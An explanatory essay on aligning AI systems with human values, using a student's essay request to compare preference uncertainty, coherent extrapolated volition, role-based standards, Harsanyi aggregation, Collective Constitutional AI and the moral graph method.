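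Take a chatbot that gives a 40% chance to Ruth mainly wanting to be done with the assignment, in which case the essay is worth 4 to her, and a 60% chance to her mainly wanting to learn, in which case it is worth −2. Writing it straight away is worth

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.4

If the chatbot asks first and Ruth answers accurately, it writes the essay only when she is better off with it. That is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, or 1.4 after subtracting 0.2 for the bother of a question.

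But Ruth is tired, and she might say "just write it" even when she mainly wants to learn. If she would do that 80% of the time, asking is worth only 0.44. If she would always do it, asking is worth 0.2, less than not asking. So the method works better the more her answer depends on what she cares about rather than on how tired she is.

The chatbot could give less weight to what she says at ten at night, but it would then need a theory of when her answers are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this theory can't be derived from her behaviour alone, so someone has to supply it, and that person decides what counts as informed. Russell also discusses malicious and changing preferences, so he doesn't regard uncertainty about preferences as a complete solution.

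A chatbot can also become too certain to ask. With the numbers above, and if Ruth answers accurately, asking her is better than writing the essay at once only while the chance that she mainly wants to learn is above 10%. If the chatbot treats each essay it has written for her as evidence that she wants essays, its estimate of that chance may soon fall below 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls the general problem *fully updated deference*. Once a machine has learned everything its model allows, it has no more reason to defer, even if the model is wrong.

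### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI, far more capable than any person, should work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. The proposal goes beyond the full-information accounts in the previous section because it also changes people's characters and lets them develop together.

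He didn't intend it for chatbots, but Ruth's case shows that longer extrapolations are harder to judge. If she knew about the extension, she would probably ask for it. If she were more like the person she wishes she were, she would have started the essay last week. After ten more years of learning and talking to other people, she might have no interest in history and might be glad that the chatbot let her fail the course.

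A developer can check the first of these predictions by telling Ruth about the extension and seeing what she does. The later ones can't be checked this way, because the person who could confirm them doesn't exist. Asking the present Ruth doesn't help much, because if she rejects a prediction, it may be wrong or it may be right about something she can't yet see, and her rejection doesn't show which. Errors also build up. If an extrapolation has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are right.

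Good results on short predictions would be some reason to trust slightly longer ones. They would be much weaker evidence about changes of character, because those require a judgement about which changes are improvements. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to govern how the system extrapolates those wishes. But the designers would still have to write the initial procedure, and so would make the first decision about what counts as knowing more. They would also need a detailed model of how people think, which nobody has. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is far from clear how to put this and similar proposals into practice.

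### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea, common to Russell's proposal and the usual description of RLHF, that an AI system should ultimately satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct preferences out of values and reasons, and that different values don't always fit on a single scale. When shopping for groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade quality against cost, so a reward function may represent their preferences well enough. It is less suitable for an assistant that helps someone for years in every part of her life.

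In their view, informed preferences solve part of the problem. An assistant could aim at what Ruth would want if she knew about the extension or had thought harder about why she enrolled. But suppose that after a year of having essays written for her, she no longer cares about writing. She hasn't learned a fact or corrected a mistake, so neither her earlier nor her later preference is the informed one. If the assistant served whichever preference she has now, it could also succeed by changing what she wants.

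One proposal is that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role. A tutoring program provided by a college would follow the standards of a good tutor. It would help a student plan her work, and would question her argument and comment on her draft. A general assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, and give her information without pretending to know the answer to a hard choice. It would recognise that her values can matter more than her latest request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others.

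This ideal rules out writing the essay without saying anything to Ruth first, but it leaves some of her case open. Her wish to learn is a reason to coach her, while respect for her autonomy is a reason to tell her about the extension and then write the essay if she still asks, unless doing so wrongs her classmates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have settled such matters, which they think society should decide collectively.

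They also argue that RLHF already works this way, whatever developers call it. Raters judge which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which one they would like to receive, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This description fits the instructions OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters better than the word "preference" does.

A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will still misapply a standard of accuracy, but the developer can correct her without claiming anything about what she really wants.

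### Who has to agree

Someone has to set these standards, and adding up everyone's preferences is the obvious way to do it. The usual argument for that is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's preferences follow the standard axioms of rational choice, the AI system's preferences do too, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its scores must be a weighted sum of theirs:

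U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x to person i and wᵢ is her weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs. This condition matters here because people with conflicting beliefs can support the same policy. For example, a student and a tutor might both support letting a chatbot write essays, the student because he expects nobody to notice and the tutor because she expects software to catch every case. They agree only because at least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement is a poor reason to adopt the policy.

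The paper's own objections are mostly about what people were asked. Users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers could fairly measure their enjoyment, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot should reproduce the stories, and the team suggests that copyright holders might have a veto. To judge harmful language, a developer might choose raters from the groups that the language affects, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. This is one of the few concrete answers in this literature to the question of who counts as informed.

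Instead of adding up people's preferences, the team wants the people each kind of AI system affects to negotiate its standards. They expect this to be more realistic than a single benevolent system working for everyone, since companies and governments would have little reason to build one and it would concentrate enormous power. Agreed limits could let AI systems serve many different purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish roughly this kind of standard for their chatbots, but the companies wrote those standards themselves.

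People may fail to agree. The team replies that each group can use its own system where that system has little effect on outsiders. Where the effects are large, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, and they concede that some disagreements could end in conflict or exploitation. Ruth's case falls between these two. If the college's tutoring program declines to write her essay, she can open another chatbot that will, and the college's agreement with its students doesn't bind the company that runs the other chatbot.

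They would also accept standards that people *would* agree on if they negotiated, which saves time. But somebody then has to predict the agreement, which again raises the difficulty of checking an extrapolation. A developer could test some of these predictions by holding a real negotiation.

A defender of preferences would be partly right to say that the target hasn't really changed, because people negotiate by expressing preferences about standards, and the data would still consist of what they say and choose. But the developer would use that data differently. A person who negotiates can give reasons, learn that one of her beliefs is false and propose an exception, while a reward model receives only her choice.

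Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a distinction that Edelman and colleagues drew in 2025 between *thin* and *thick* values. A thin value records what someone favours with little justification, so it may come from addiction, manipulation or an imbalance of power without anyone being able to tell. A thick value includes enough of the reasons for others to judge whether it should become a norm. For example, "Ruth wants the essay" is thin, while "Ruth wants to pass this course because she needs the certificate for a job" is thick and gives the chatbot a reason to mention the extension.

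Li also applies the role-based idea to hospitals, where nurses may put more weight on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference. She worries that negotiation relies on communities to state their values, and that those with fewer means of organising could do this less well and end up with worse-aligned systems.

### A constitution written by the public

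Two experiments have tried to collect something closer to people's standards than choices between answers are. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, to help write the principles for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add any.

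The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates gives higher scores to statements that both groups like. If group A makes up two thirds of the voters, a statement that 98% of A and 60% of B accept has 85% support overall but scores only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74. Only the second would pass the cutoff of 0.723, which the team chose to give 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using.

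*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than raters' choices, but says this procedure is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but does little for a small minority whose members don't form one of the groups, such as students with a rare disability.

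About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
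| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (nine categories) | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

Raters also compared the two models for harm. The models differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one winning about 53% of comparisons, but the paper labels the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer.

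The principles changed the model, apparently without making it less capable. It's harder to say whether the model did what the participants wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also didn't show participants examples of a chatbot's behaviour or let them discuss the statements with one another, and they acknowledge that both could have helped.

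Broad statements can win agreement by not specifying what to do when they conflict. Participants supported statements such as that the AI should always do the right thing and that it should promote self-motivation. Promoting self-motivation could mean coaching Ruth on her essay, while being helpful could mean writing it for her. The constitution doesn't rank its principles, so training resolves the conflict without any participant having considered it.

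Nobody in this process decided what counts as informed. The team screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, but otherwise accepted votes as given. The participants had more power over the standards than hired raters usually do. They had less than in Coyne's authority role because the researchers chose the cutoff, merged and reworded statements, and removed some that training couldn't implement, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

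### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the comments Polis collects may be slogans, policies or vague hopes. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well, not just useful for the choice at hand. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects something she values, while whether it is open is merely practical.

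The study recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider. If a participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when the participant had lived by it. It then wrote a *values card*, a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card.

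For Ruth's request, one card might list signs of what she hopes to get from the course, points where she is stuck, and questions that would let her find her own argument. This gives a chatbot much more guidance than "be helpful" would.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The team counted a person as wiser if the new value made the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with something else. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

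The team used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows to the values judged wiser. Suppose people judge "practise the skill" wiser than "finish on time", and "find out why she is taking the course" wiser than "practise the skill". If the team only counted the arrows pointing to each value, "practise the skill" and "find out why she is taking the course" would tie with one each. PageRank, with its usual setting, gives "finish on time" 18% of the total score, "practise the skill" 34% and "find out why she is taking the course" 47%.

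It does so even though nobody compared that value with finishing on time. The method assumes that such judgements carry over from one pair to the next, but Klingefjord and colleagues found support for this over only one step. Their 100 arrows represent direct comparisons of at most 3% of the possible pairs of values.

In the team's survey, about 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The team also reports that in some cases, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts in advance.

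In another test, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and chose the ones they thought it would be wise to apply. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. The rates would also be similar if the cards were too general to favour any situation, or if participants chose whatever sounded good.

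The team did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work. The results therefore show what people said about values, but not how a chatbot that followed those values would treat people.

### Whether approval shows that people are better informed

The moral graph depends on participants to recognise wisdom, and they judged it from stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change in values seem plausibly wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to the model's biases. In a fair test, half the participants would read a story in which someone moves from "finish on time" to "practise the skill", and the other half would read the reverse. If majorities approved of both changes, their votes would reflect how the stories were written.

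The survey answers have a similar weakness. GPT-4 turned each participant's own remarks into a well-written card, and most people would probably like the result. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called a chatbot fair when it was only agreeing with them. Feeling represented is good evidence that people find a process acceptable, which matters for Gabriel's purposes, but it doesn't show that they know more than they did before.

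Neither experiment set out to correct factual mistakes. A participant who believed something false about abortion could complete the interview, produce a thoughtful card and still hold the belief. Ranking values cannot give an accurate answer to the question about the rioters' weapons. Talking about values may have brought some participants closer to their reflective preferences, as many felt it had, but not to their informed ones.

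The researchers could test whether missing information affected the results by giving a random half of the participants accurate information before the interviews and votes, then comparing the two halves. For requests like Ruth's, that might be evidence about how students perform in exams after a chatbot has written their coursework. If both halves favour the same values, lacking that information probably made little difference. If they don't, the uninformed half's approval is a poor guide to what those people would want if they had it. Somebody would still have to choose the evidence, but the participants could at least see who had chosen it and object.

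A longer trial would follow what happens to users. A college could randomly assign students to a chatbot that writes essays on request or to one that coaches them, and test at the end of term what they can write without help. It could then show them the results and ask which chatbot they would choose for the next course. Ruth, who enrolled to learn, might well pick the coach. A classmate who enrolled for the certificate could read the same results and still want his essay written for him, and the college would have to decide, on grounds other than his informed preference, whether its chatbot should write it.
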